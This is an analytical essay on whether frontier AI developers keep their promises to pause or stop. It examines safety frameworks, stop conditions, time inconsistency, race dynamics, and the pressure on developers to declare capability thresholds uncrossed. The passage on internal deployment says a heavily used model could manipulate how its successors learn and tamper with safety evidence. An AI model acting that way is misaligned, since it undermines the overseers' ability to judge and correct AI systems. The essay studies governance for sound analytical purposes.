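# Do AI developers keep their promises to pause or shut down under pressure?

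## What developers have promised, and what keeping the promise means

*Frontier developers* are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Several have promised to pause training, hold back a release, restrict their own use of a model or withdraw a product if the model proves dangerous before adequate safeguards are ready. They publish these promises in *safety frameworks*, which are policies on catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, or one that automates cyberattacks or AI research.

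Most frameworks contain *capability thresholds*, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the developer must either strengthen its safeguards or stop. The accompanying promise is called an *if-then commitment* because it has the form "if a model can do this, then we will do that". A *stop condition* is an if-then commitment whose promised action is a halt of some kind.

### Where the promises came from

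METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, put forward the idea of committing in advance to pause in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic defined levels of capability, matched each with required protections, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework.

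In May 2024 the promise spread across the industry, at least on paper, when sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish frameworks that set risk thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. Publishing a framework was the easiest of the commitments to meet, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues noted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not done so.

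### The stages at which a developer can stop

Training begins with *pretraining*, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Only a halt before or during pretraining prevents a more dangerous model from coming into existence. As METR notes, a developer with poor security runs a risk merely by possessing a dangerous model, because a thief who copies its *weights*, the numbers that training produces, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used to require the company to compare each model in pretraining with the model that already needed stronger security. If the new model was as capable, Anthropic would pause until the stronger security was in place and the company had established that it was sufficient.

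In *reinforcement learning (RL) training*, which comes later, the developer rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. A company that halts at this stage already has a working model. The frameworks mostly don't distinguish between the two kinds of training. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all refer to stopping or pausing "development", so a company that suspended RL training on one model while it pretrained the next could still claim to have kept its word.

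*Internal deployment* is the developer's own use of a model, whether or not the public can use it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains why this stage can do harm. A model that a company uses heavily in its own research has the opportunity to manipulate how its successors learn and to tamper with the evidence people use to judge their safety. At Google DeepMind, once a model reaches the company's threshold for AI research ability, large-scale internal use may start only after an internal body has approved a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

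Next, a developer can halt *release*, either by withholding the model from outsiders or by giving it only to a few vetted ones. Developers promise this slightly more often than the other halts. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Finally, a developer can *withdraw* a model that customers already use. Anthropic's version 2.2 also committed the company to replacing such a model with a weaker one if milder measures were not enough, and to deleting the weights if it could not secure them.

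### The five parts of a stop condition

A stop condition has five parts, and a developer can be firm about some and vague about others. The *trigger* is the ability, event or finding that activates the condition. The *judge* decides whether the trigger has occurred. The *action* is what the developer then stops doing. The *lift condition* is what must be true before it may resume. The *rule for amendment* sets out who may change the text and how.

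Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead, meaning that it has built, or will imminently build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. "Highly capable" means either that the company's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Anthropic counts progress as doubled only if one year brings as much as two years would at the baseline rate. If the baseline is a ninefold gain per year, from three times the computing power used three times as efficiently, two years of progress multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold is roughly an 81-fold gain in a single year.

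Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the judgment, and the promised action is a delay "as needed". The delay ends when Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or when it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. A rival's progress would therefore end the delay even if the danger had not changed.

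In the other situation, every competitor that has or nearly has a highly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Anthropic then promises to match their precautions and to delay until it has done so. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival, where Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to guard the company's mission. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect. It has changed the policy often, with nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them since February 2026, though several of these made only small changes.

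Promises made outside the frameworks tend to lack most of the parts of a complete promise. In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Amodei 2026). This goes further than anything in the company's policy, because the promised action is to stop altogether. But the trigger is a change in the company's own beliefs, which outsiders cannot observe, and the promise does not specify when work could resume or how its terms could be changed.

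The conditions for lifting a halt get less attention than the triggers for one, and probably deserve more. A careful condition ends the halt only when safeguards exist and work, as Anthropic's old rule on pretraining did. Amazon comes close, since it will not deploy a model until it has "identified and implemented" further safeguards. Meta's halt on development lasts only until the company has *identified* adequate mitigations. OpenAI is to halt until it has *specified* safeguards that would meet its highest standard. Read literally, that halt could end once the safeguards are described in writing, although OpenAI separately requires safeguards during the development of such a model. Meta's procedure is also unusual because amending the framework can lead to the end of a pause. While development is paused, staff examine whether other barriers stand between the model and a catastrophe. If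 they find some, they add new threat scenarios to the framework and reclassify the model.

### The wording, developer by developer

The table gives the wording that seven large developers use about stopping. Anthropic's row is based on the July 2026 version of its policy. The other six rows use wording quoted in 2025 by METR and by Stelling and colleagues, and any of those companies may have revised its text since. "Marginal risk" in the first row means the risk that a model adds to existing risk, given other developers' models and safeguards.

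| Developer | Stage | "Will" or "may" | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3.4) | Development and deployment of "highly capable" models | "Will delay", in the two situations described above; otherwise "would strongly consider pausing" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must also approve if the case rests largely on marginal risk |
| OpenAI (version 2) | Development at the "Critical" threshold; release at the "High" threshold | Firm: "halt further development"; "do not deploy" | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal safety group |
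| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Further development; release; large-scale internal use at the AI research threshold | No verb of stopping; deployment "only after" approval of a safety case | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Meta | Development at the "critical" threshold; release at the "high" threshold | "Will stop development"; "do not release" | No officer named in the stop clause |
| Microsoft | Development and deployment | "Will pause" | No officer named in the stop clause |
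| Amazon | Release | "Will not deploy" | No officer named in the stop clause |
| xAI | Systems already running; release | "May temporarily fully shut down"; numerical criteria for release | No officer named in the stop clause |

Microsoft's promise is the plainest of the seven. If the company finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause both development and deployment until its methods improve enough to do so. But Microsoft decides what counts as "sufficiently". xAI's criteria for release are clearer, because they are numbers that anyone with the test could check. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. But xAI's promise to shut a system down is weaker, since the company says only that it "may" do so, and only where the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

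Google DeepMind does not quite promise to stop. It gives examples of when it will deem a model's risk acceptable for further development or deployment, and one is when the model's security matches what others apply to similar models. OpenAI words its commitments firmly but also includes a competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer lower its safeguards because of what rivals do. In all seven cases, the company itself makes the final decision.

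Anthropic has since added a different kind of promise. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The wait starts when a new model arrives and ends on a set date, so deciding when it applies takes almost no judgment. But a set date also means the wait ends after two weeks whatever the company has learned about the model, and Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days.

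### How outside assessors scored the promises

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the developer has a clear policy to put development on hold when it cannot achieve the safeguards it requires. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest on it, at 50%, which means moderate treatment with important gaps. The other eight scored 25% or less.

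The four commitments that received higher marks all have limits. OpenAI commits to halting development but does not address withdrawal. Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models but used weaker language about models already deployed. Meta's commitment is clear, but it applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model only as dangerous as one already available might never trigger it. The assessors call xAI's commitment "heavily hedged".

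There are reasons to be cautious about the ranking. The assessors say they score discretionary language lower than firm commitments, yet they gave xAI's "may" at least twice the mark of Microsoft's "will". METR, which recorded only whether each element was present, found a condition for halting development at Microsoft and none at xAI. Both exercises also examined the companies' texts rather than their conduct. These doubts do not affect the general finding that no developer in the study came near a complete and binding promise to stop.

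One of the four higher scores is also out of date. Stelling and colleagues based Anthropic's score on a pause commitment in version 2.2 of its policy, and Anthropic removed that commitment in its February 2026 rewrite.

### When a promise holds, and the four ways out

A stop condition *holds* if the developer declares it met when the evidence warrants it, takes the promised action, continues that action until it has satisfied the lift condition, and does not loosen the stop condition's wording in the meantime.

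This strict test excludes some things that look like successes. A developer that pauses when no condition required it to has shown that it will make a sacrifice for safety, but it has not kept a promise to stop. Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027 is an example, since Amodei said that no incident prompted it. A conditional promise whose trigger has never occurred has not been tested, so it does not count as kept either. And a promise that a developer "may" stop cannot meaningfully fail the test, because no conduct would break it.

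A developer that does not want to stop has four exits:

- It can decline to declare the condition met. The room for this is plain from a notice of February 2026, in which Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, while conceding that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".
- It can rewrite the condition, as Anthropic did when it replaced its pause commitment with promises that depend on its competitors.
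- It can waive the condition and leave the text alone. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, has the power to accept "any residual risks" and approve a release after hearing the internal safety group's advice.
- It can obey in name only. Imagine a company that halts the training run which crossed the threshold and starts a near-identical one under another name.

A developer can take one of these exits in good faith. A test result can be ambiguous, and a threshold written two years earlier can turn out to be in the wrong place. But some exits are much easier for outsiders to see than others. A rewrite is visible if the developer publishes the old and new versions, as Anthropic does. When a few executives decide that a model with a borderline result falls just short of the threshold, there may be no public record of how close the call was.

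## Why a promise to stop is hard to keep when the time comes

A developer can sincerely promise to stop and still find, once the dangerous model exists, that it would do better to carry on. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, which means that a plan that was best for someone when they made it is no longer best for them when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) analyzes this problem for governments, using a flood plain as one example. The government would like nobody to build there, so it says it will not pay for dams. But if people build houses anyway, its best choice at that point is to protect them. People expect this, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the dams.

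Patents are closer to the AI case because the government makes a promise rather than a threat. It offers inventors a temporary monopoly. But once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it. A government that decided afresh each time would cancel the patent, and inventors who expected that would invent less. A developer that promises to stop is in a similar position if its reward comes early. Safety-minded researchers might join because of the promise, or lawmakers might hold off on regulating. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the developer has already had these benefits and would only lose by stopping.

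Kydland and Prescott show the gap in a model with two periods. Write π₂ for the policy in the second period, x₁ and x₂ for what people do in each period, and S for society's welfare. People's choices follow the rules X₁ and X₂, and X₁ depends on π₂ because people anticipate it. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes x₁ as fixed, so its best choice satisfies

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

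A government that could bind itself in the first period would add a further term to the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁)

The extra term, which is the effect of the expected policy on earlier behaviour, drops out in the second period because that behaviour is already in the past. The government doesn't have to be short-sighted or selfish to abandon the better plan. Kydland and Prescott assume that it considers the whole future and that its goals stay the same, and it still abandons the plan. So a company's leaders may sincerely promise to stop and still not do it. AI developers may also have far more to lose by stopping when the condition applies than they did when they made the promise, which this model leaves out.

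### Binding oneself and announcing an intention

The standard example of a solution is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without being drawn to his death. The philosopher Jon Elster based a theory of self-binding on this story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In Verbeek's restatement in *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007), a person commits herself when she acts now to remove some of her later options, and this is easier than resisting temptation later would have been. Being tied to the mast meets this definition, but a firm resolution to ignore the Sirens does not, because it leaves every option open.

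A penalty can help hold people to a commitment even when nothing physically prevents them from breaking it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Buying at a higher price would gain him at most $4,000, so he no longer has a reason to do it, and a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

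The seller can undo the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A stop condition that a developer's own chief executive can waive is even weaker because, like a bet with oneself, it can be cancelled without anyone else's agreement.

Most developers have pledged their reputations instead. Schelling thought this was sometimes the only way to commit, but that it worked only if outsiders could see both the original position and the final outcome. He also described how people get out of commitments without appearing to. They reinterpret the original promise, preferably in a way the other side finds persuasive, or they broaden the subject until nobody can compare the result with what they first said. A developer that replaces a numerical threshold with a broad judgment about overall risk may have good scientific reasons, but the change also makes that comparison harder.

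Elster later became more doubtful. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he attributes much of the change to criticism from his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that political actors try to bind other people and never themselves. Elster considers this too stark but closer to the truth about constitutions than his earlier view. He also points out that Ulysses put wax in the rowers' ears. The ropes held only as long as the people who could untie them didn't hear the song. In an AI company, directors and employees who own shares have about the same financial temptation to continue as the chief executive, so they may not hold the company to a promise to stop.

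Announcing an intention still has some value. Verbeek argues against Elster that a decision can itself give a person reason to act. People make plans because they expect to be hurried and to judge badly at the last minute, and a plan serves its purpose only if they don't reconsider it whenever they feel like it. On this view, a developer that wrote its stop condition calmly in advance has some reason to trust it over what its executives think in the week of a launch. But Verbeek allows a person to reconsider a plan when new information arrives. New information arrives constantly in AI development, so a developer that wants to reconsider will usually have an opportunity.

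### The developer's sum

A simple model shows how large a penalty would have to be. Let C be what stopping costs the developer, including lost revenue and lost ground against rivals. Let r be the amount by which stopping reduces the probability of a disaster, and L the loss that the developer would itself bear if the disaster happened. Stopping then saves the developer rL on average, and its net cost is C − rL. Let B be the cost of the developer's cheapest exit. The developer stops if

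B ≥ C − rL

The model and its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. Suppose that L is 40 (in billions of dollars, say) and that stopping reduces the probability of disaster by 5 percentage points, so rL is 2.

| Situation | C | rL | B must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promise as first made | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| A rival continues, and r falls to a quarter | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
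| Commercial growth then raises C tenfold | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |

Suppose breaking the promise would lose the developer trust worth 4 units. At first, that loss is enough to make the developer keep the promise, so the promise is credible. It is no longer enough when a rival carries on, because stopping then removes only a quarter as much of the danger. After the commercial growth, the loss is less than a tenth of what would be needed. The promise stops being credible even though nobody has lied and its wording hasn't changed.

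Growth matters much more than rivalry in this example, partly because of the numbers used, but also because rivalry's effect is generally limited. If stopping becomes entirely useless because a rival continues, r falls to zero and the required B rises to C. Rivalry can't raise it further unless stopping makes a disaster more likely, whereas commercial growth can raise it without limit.

A developer with rL greater than C would stop without any promise. A promise matters only when stopping would otherwise be against the developer's interest and the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough to change that.

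L, the developer's own loss, leaves out most of the harm a catastrophe could do. A company cannot lose much more than it is worth, while a catastrophe could harm millions of people who have no stake in the company. Suppose the total harm would be 4,000, of which the developer bears 40. In the first row of the table, stopping costs the developer 5 and prevents expected harm of 0.05 × 4,000 = 200, so the world is much better off if the developer stops. But the developer bears only 2 of that 200, which is less than the 5 it would lose by stopping. The other 198 will not affect its decision unless a court, a regulator or conscience makes the company take that harm into account.

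Conscience could help. If the company's leaders gave other people's losses just 2% of the weight of their own, the loss they weigh against the cost of stopping would rise from 2 to about 6, so they would stop at a cost of 5 even with no penalty. But if the cost of stopping, C, were 50 and no rival continued, they would need a weight of about 24%. Concern for others that is strong enough to make leaders stop a small company may therefore be too weak to make them stop a large one.

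B also depends on whether anyone notices. If the developer would lose 10 from exposure and outsiders have a 90% chance of detecting the breach, the expected loss is 9. At a 20% chance it is only 2, which is too little even in the first row. The developer can also choose how to get out of its promise, so B equals the loss from the least damaging way out. Suppose it would lose 9 by publicly rewriting the promise but only 2 by quietly deciding that a borderline model falls just below the threshold. B is then 2, and doubling the loss from public rewriting would not change it.

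### What raises the cost of stopping

Several pressures move C, and some of them also move r or B:

- **Rivals' releases.** Customers who can get a comparable model elsewhere are quicker to leave a developer that has stopped. Not all of the twelve developers whose frameworks METR counted compete at the frontier, but a customer needs only one alternative that does.
- **Investors.** Training a frontier model takes money that investors put up years before they see a return, and a halt postpones the return. A company that must raise funds within months has a higher C than one with the same revenue and plenty of cash.
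- **Customers.** A developer that withdraws a model gives up the revenue from it for as long as the withdrawal lasts. A business ten times the size forgoes ten times as much per month, which is all that it takes to move C from 5 to 50.
- **Governments.** A government that wants its own country's companies in front can make stopping more expensive, for instance by giving contracts to whoever continues. It could also do the reverse, by penalising a breach or by requiring every rival to stop. The promises that companies made at the Seoul summit were voluntary, so they involved neither.
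- **The use of models to build their successors.** If AI progress multiplies ninefold in a year, a developer that halts completely for three months while rivals keep going falls behind by a factor of about 1.7, the fourth root of 9. At 81-fold a year, which Anthropic's current policy would count as a doubling of speed on that baseline, the same three months would put it behind by a factor of 3.

The last of these pressures grows with the danger. When a model can do much of a company's research, it most needs careful examination before anyone uses it, but the company also loses the most by going without it for a few months.

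### A model of the race

The inequality treats a rival's behaviour as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers would choose if each were responding to the others. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety offsets one unit of capability, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

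A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0, it doesn't mind who wins. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its choice alone.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that comes to 1 or more. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to the team. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The team stops cutting when the gain no longer exceeds the added risk, at se/μ = 1/n. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to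 lose by being reckless.

The effect of information is less intuitive. Setting e = 1 and μ = 2 in the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that discovers it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second team, so it chooses safety equal to its lead divided by e. The smaller its lead, the less careful it can be while staying ahead.

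There are exceptions. Extra competitors make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. For instance, at μ = 10 and e = 1, the probability of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Public information can also be safer than private information when both μ and e are low.

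These percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. The model assumes one race with one finish, equal enmity between every pair of teams, and a direct trade of safety for speed. No team can make a binding promise, there is no regulator, and a careless team gets no warning accident before a disaster. The model shows that developers can end up with very low safety even if none of them wants a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to move away from this equilibrium, which would mean making promises to each other.

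The result on information also complicates the case for openness. Outsiders need to know whether a developer has met its stop condition, because otherwise B is small. But publishing how far each developer has got may make a close race more dangerous. An assessor could in principle report whether the stop condition has been met while keeping the developer's progress confidential.

### The case against a rigid promise

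Making B enormous would be a mistake if the promise is a bad one. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, gives the example of a central bank with orders to keep inflation at 2%. That rule is sensible in ordinary years but harmful in a banking panic or a war, and nobody can list every justified exception in advance. Developers have to write capability thresholds before they have seen the models, so mistakes are, if anything, more likely. If a threshold catches a harmless model, the company incurs C without reducing risk.

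Stopping alone can also make disaster more likely. Suppose a careful developer is on course to finish first with a 10% chance of disaster, and that if it stops, a careless rival will finish first with a 20% chance. Stopping then raises the probability of disaster by 10 percentage points, so r is −0.1. With L at 40 and C at 5, stopping leaves the developer worse off by 5 + 4 = 9, and the rest of the world is worse off too. An unbreakable promise would force the developer to do harm here. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it dropped its pause commitment.

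I would not dismiss either objection, and neither should a regulator.

Both objections are correct but incomplete. A developer that only wanted the revenue would say the same things, and it would be judging its rival's carelessness while its own C was at stake. The second objection also assumes that pausing loses the race, but a developer with a long lead could stop for a while, make its model safer and still finish first.

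Verbeek gives a useful example for telling a good change of mind from a bad one. Mark, aged eleven, finds girls repellent but expects this to change, because he has noticed that older boys do not. He would be foolish to bind himself against the change, since he has no reason, as Ulysses did, to think that his later self will judge badly. A developer that raises a threshold after better experiments is in Mark's position. One that raises it in the week the old threshold would have blocked a launch looks more like Ulysses, even if its experiments are just as good.

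### Exits that cost something

A promise can be both flexible and credible if it has an escape clause that harms whoever uses it. Lohmann modeled one version in 1992, using central banks. A government gives control of monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the power to dismiss the banker if it accepts some political damage. That damage deters the government in ordinary times, but in an extreme crisis it would accept the damage, and the banker, who knows this, gives way just far enough to keep the job. The government never has to dismiss anyone, and the banker compromises only when the pressure is extreme.

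The penalty for using a stop condition's escape clause must be larger than the developer's gain from continuing in ordinary circumstances, but smaller than the loss from stopping when stopping would be a disaster. With the earlier numbers, the ordinary gain from continuing is 3 and the net loss from handing the race to a careless rival is 9, so a penalty of 6 separates the cases. But if C rises to 50, the ordinary gain becomes 48 and the developer would readily pay 6, so a penalty that doesn't grow with the company eventually stops deterring it.

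A better arrangement makes the penalty for breaking a promise depend on the reason for breaking it. Lohmann calls this penalty an *audience cost* because it comes from people who watch the institution and can punish a breach. From 1973, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a target for the money supply every year. It regularly missed the target, explained why to a small audience of experts, and kept its reputation. The experts could tell a justified miss from an excuse. Voters had more power to punish the bank but could not have told the difference.

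AI developers have a similar problem with their audiences. Technical assessors may recognise a badly placed threshold, but they can't do much to a company that ignores them. Customers and voters could do a great deal, but few will read a safety case. Lohmann's answer is to combine audiences, so that some understand the details and others respond to a simple public signal, such as the dismissal of a central banker. The equivalent here might be an announcement that a chief executive has overruled the company's safety officer, since a company that can keep this secret faces almost no penalty for it.

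Whether a promise holds also depends on who must agree to change the rules. When Germany's federal government wanted to restructure the central bank in the 1950s and again after reunification, the regional governments resisted because they appointed most of its council. The federal government got roughly what it wanted, but only after delay and political difficulty, though without economic disruption. The regional governments could make the change difficult because they had their own powers to protect and the law could not be changed without their acquiescence. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before amending the company's policy, but a right to be consulted is much weaker than a veto.

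## Deciding that a stop condition has been met

A stop condition has no effect until someone at the company decides it has been met. That decision depends on a series of smaller judgments, and the company's own people make nearly all of them.

### From a test result to an announcement

The process starts with tests. Staff choose the tasks, how much help and computing time the model gets, and which version to test, and any of these choices can change the score. Outsiders see the results that the company includes in a *system card*, the report developers publish alongside a new model.

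Some of the evidence is much more subjective than a test score. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models posed little risk of automating AI research. METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating all of it. This second objection worries me more, because better tests won't help if a company is testing for the wrong thing.

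Staff then compare the results with the threshold, and a lot depends on what they do when they are unsure. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Doubt therefore counted in favour of safeguards, although Anthropic still decided what "sufficiently far" meant. If the policy had required proof that the model was dangerous, the same evidence would not have triggered the safeguards.

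Next, staff make a recommendation to the executives. Outsiders rarely learn whether anyone disagreed. Anthropic's employees can see more because the company shares unredacted risk reports with staff who have regular clearance, according to GovAI. Staff can also report possible violations of the policy anonymously.

Executives then decide whether the condition has been met. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, but had not done so when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

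Publication is the last step, and it sometimes happens well after the events. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and the August report covered the situation on 15 July. The company disclosed one of its most consequential findings, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, to investors in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing on 10 November 2026, not in a risk report. Two days later, Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported finding no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

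### The pressure to find the threshold uncrossed

Under Anthropic's old policy, crossing the next thresholds for biological weapons and AI research would have required the company to protect its model weights against state-backed attackers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3 of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he saw no plausible way to do this in the time available except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting deployment so severely that the effect would be similar. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company", and he thought it would have had little public benefit.

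Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". The pressure also gave people a reason to describe the safeguards as on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, though he is judging his own employer. His admission about the pressure is easier to believe because it goes against the company's interest.

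A small calculation shows how this can happen without anyone lying. Let p be the probability, in the leaders' view, that the model has crossed the threshold. Let K be what it costs the company to declare this, and D what it would lose by failing to declare a real crossing, for instance through an accident or a scandal. Staying silent costs pD on average, so a company that looks only at its own costs declares when

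p > K/D

Suppose, using invented numbers, that D is 10. If the safeguards are ready and K is only 1, the company declares once it thinks a crossing is more than 10% likely. If declaring means a costly delay and K is 9, it waits until it is more than 90% sure, and its leaders might sincerely say that they want better data first. If K is 12, it never declares, however strong the evidence. Attaching a severe consequence to a threshold can therefore make a company less likely to declare that it has been crossed.

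Karnofsky's answer was to reduce the consequence of an unwelcome conclusion. He argues that a risk report is easier to write honestly when such a conclusion doesn't force the company to pause. I think he's right, but a threshold that no longer leads to a halt is not much use as a stop condition, however honestly the company applies it. The same pressure is also a reason to give the decision to someone who doesn't bear K. Karnofsky supports more outside review, but if reviewers can only comment, the company still makes the decision.

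One critic in the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post argued that the old policy had never really specified when Anthropic would pause. In the critic's view, the decision ultimately depended on whether the company's leaders thought pausing was a good idea.

### Three thresholds treated as met

Developers have sometimes treated a threshold as met before they had proof. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its *AI Safety Level 3* (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. It had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, its less strict baseline set of protections. When it launched the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had concluded that ASL-3 protections were unnecessary but might soon be needed.

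The safeguards against misuse focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic added *classifiers*, separate systems that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. It also paid outsiders to report ways around them. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access and limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them under those limits. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

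The company still had no clear answer nine months later. Karnofsky wrote that it lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after running a well-resourced randomised trial. He called this a "grey zone", in which a developer can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot convince others that it is dangerous. A halt then might last a long time without persuading anyone else to stop.

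OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI said in its system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for "High" capability, but it treated the model as "High" as a precaution. The accompanying safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring its conversations for biological content.

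In February 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, became its first release to be treated as "High" in that area. OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence but said that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It added monitoring and reserved some advanced cyber uses for vetted customers. (OpenAI went on to place a later model, GPT-6 Astra, at the higher "Critical" level.)

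In all three cases, the company responded to the precautionary finding by launching the model with extra safeguards rather than halting. None of the companies broke its promise by doing this. For example, OpenAI's rule allows the release of "High" models once sufficient safeguards are in place, and OpenAI judged that they were.

These cases suggest that developers will sometimes admit a danger before it is proven. The promises also seem to have changed what the companies did beforehand. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse without something like its policy, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. But he isn't sure it was worth the effort.

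The cases are much weaker evidence of what a company would do if declaring a threshold met meant stopping. K was fairly low each time because the safeguards were ready by launch. They may have been ready because managers worked hard to avoid a delay, which is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work. But a developer willing to act on a 10% suspicion by adding a few classifiers might still demand near-certainty before giving up a year of training.

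### What a number settles

OpenAI's biological threshold depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help. Two experts could watch the same novice use the same model and disagree about whether the help was meaningful. xAI's release criterion leaves much less room for disagreement, because it requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, so a model that answers 7 out of 100 fails.

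A numerical limit still leaves the developer discretion, much of it in the design of the test. Suppose a model answers 7% of restricted questions when users disguise their requests and 3% when they ask directly. If the limit falls between the two, the developer can pass by testing only direct requests. It can also train the model on questions that resemble the test until the score improves, even if the model remains just as dangerous in other ways. Outsiders can catch these tricks if they know how the company ran the test, though it's better if they can run it themselves.

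A numerical limit can also track the wrong thing. A 5% limit on answers doesn't measure how useful each answer is, so a model could pass while giving one person everything they need. A judgment about "meaningful help" could take this into account. I still prefer stop conditions that use a number with a published test and require developers to explain any decision to ignore the result, because vague wording makes it too easy to reach the convenient conclusion.

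### Two years of progress in one

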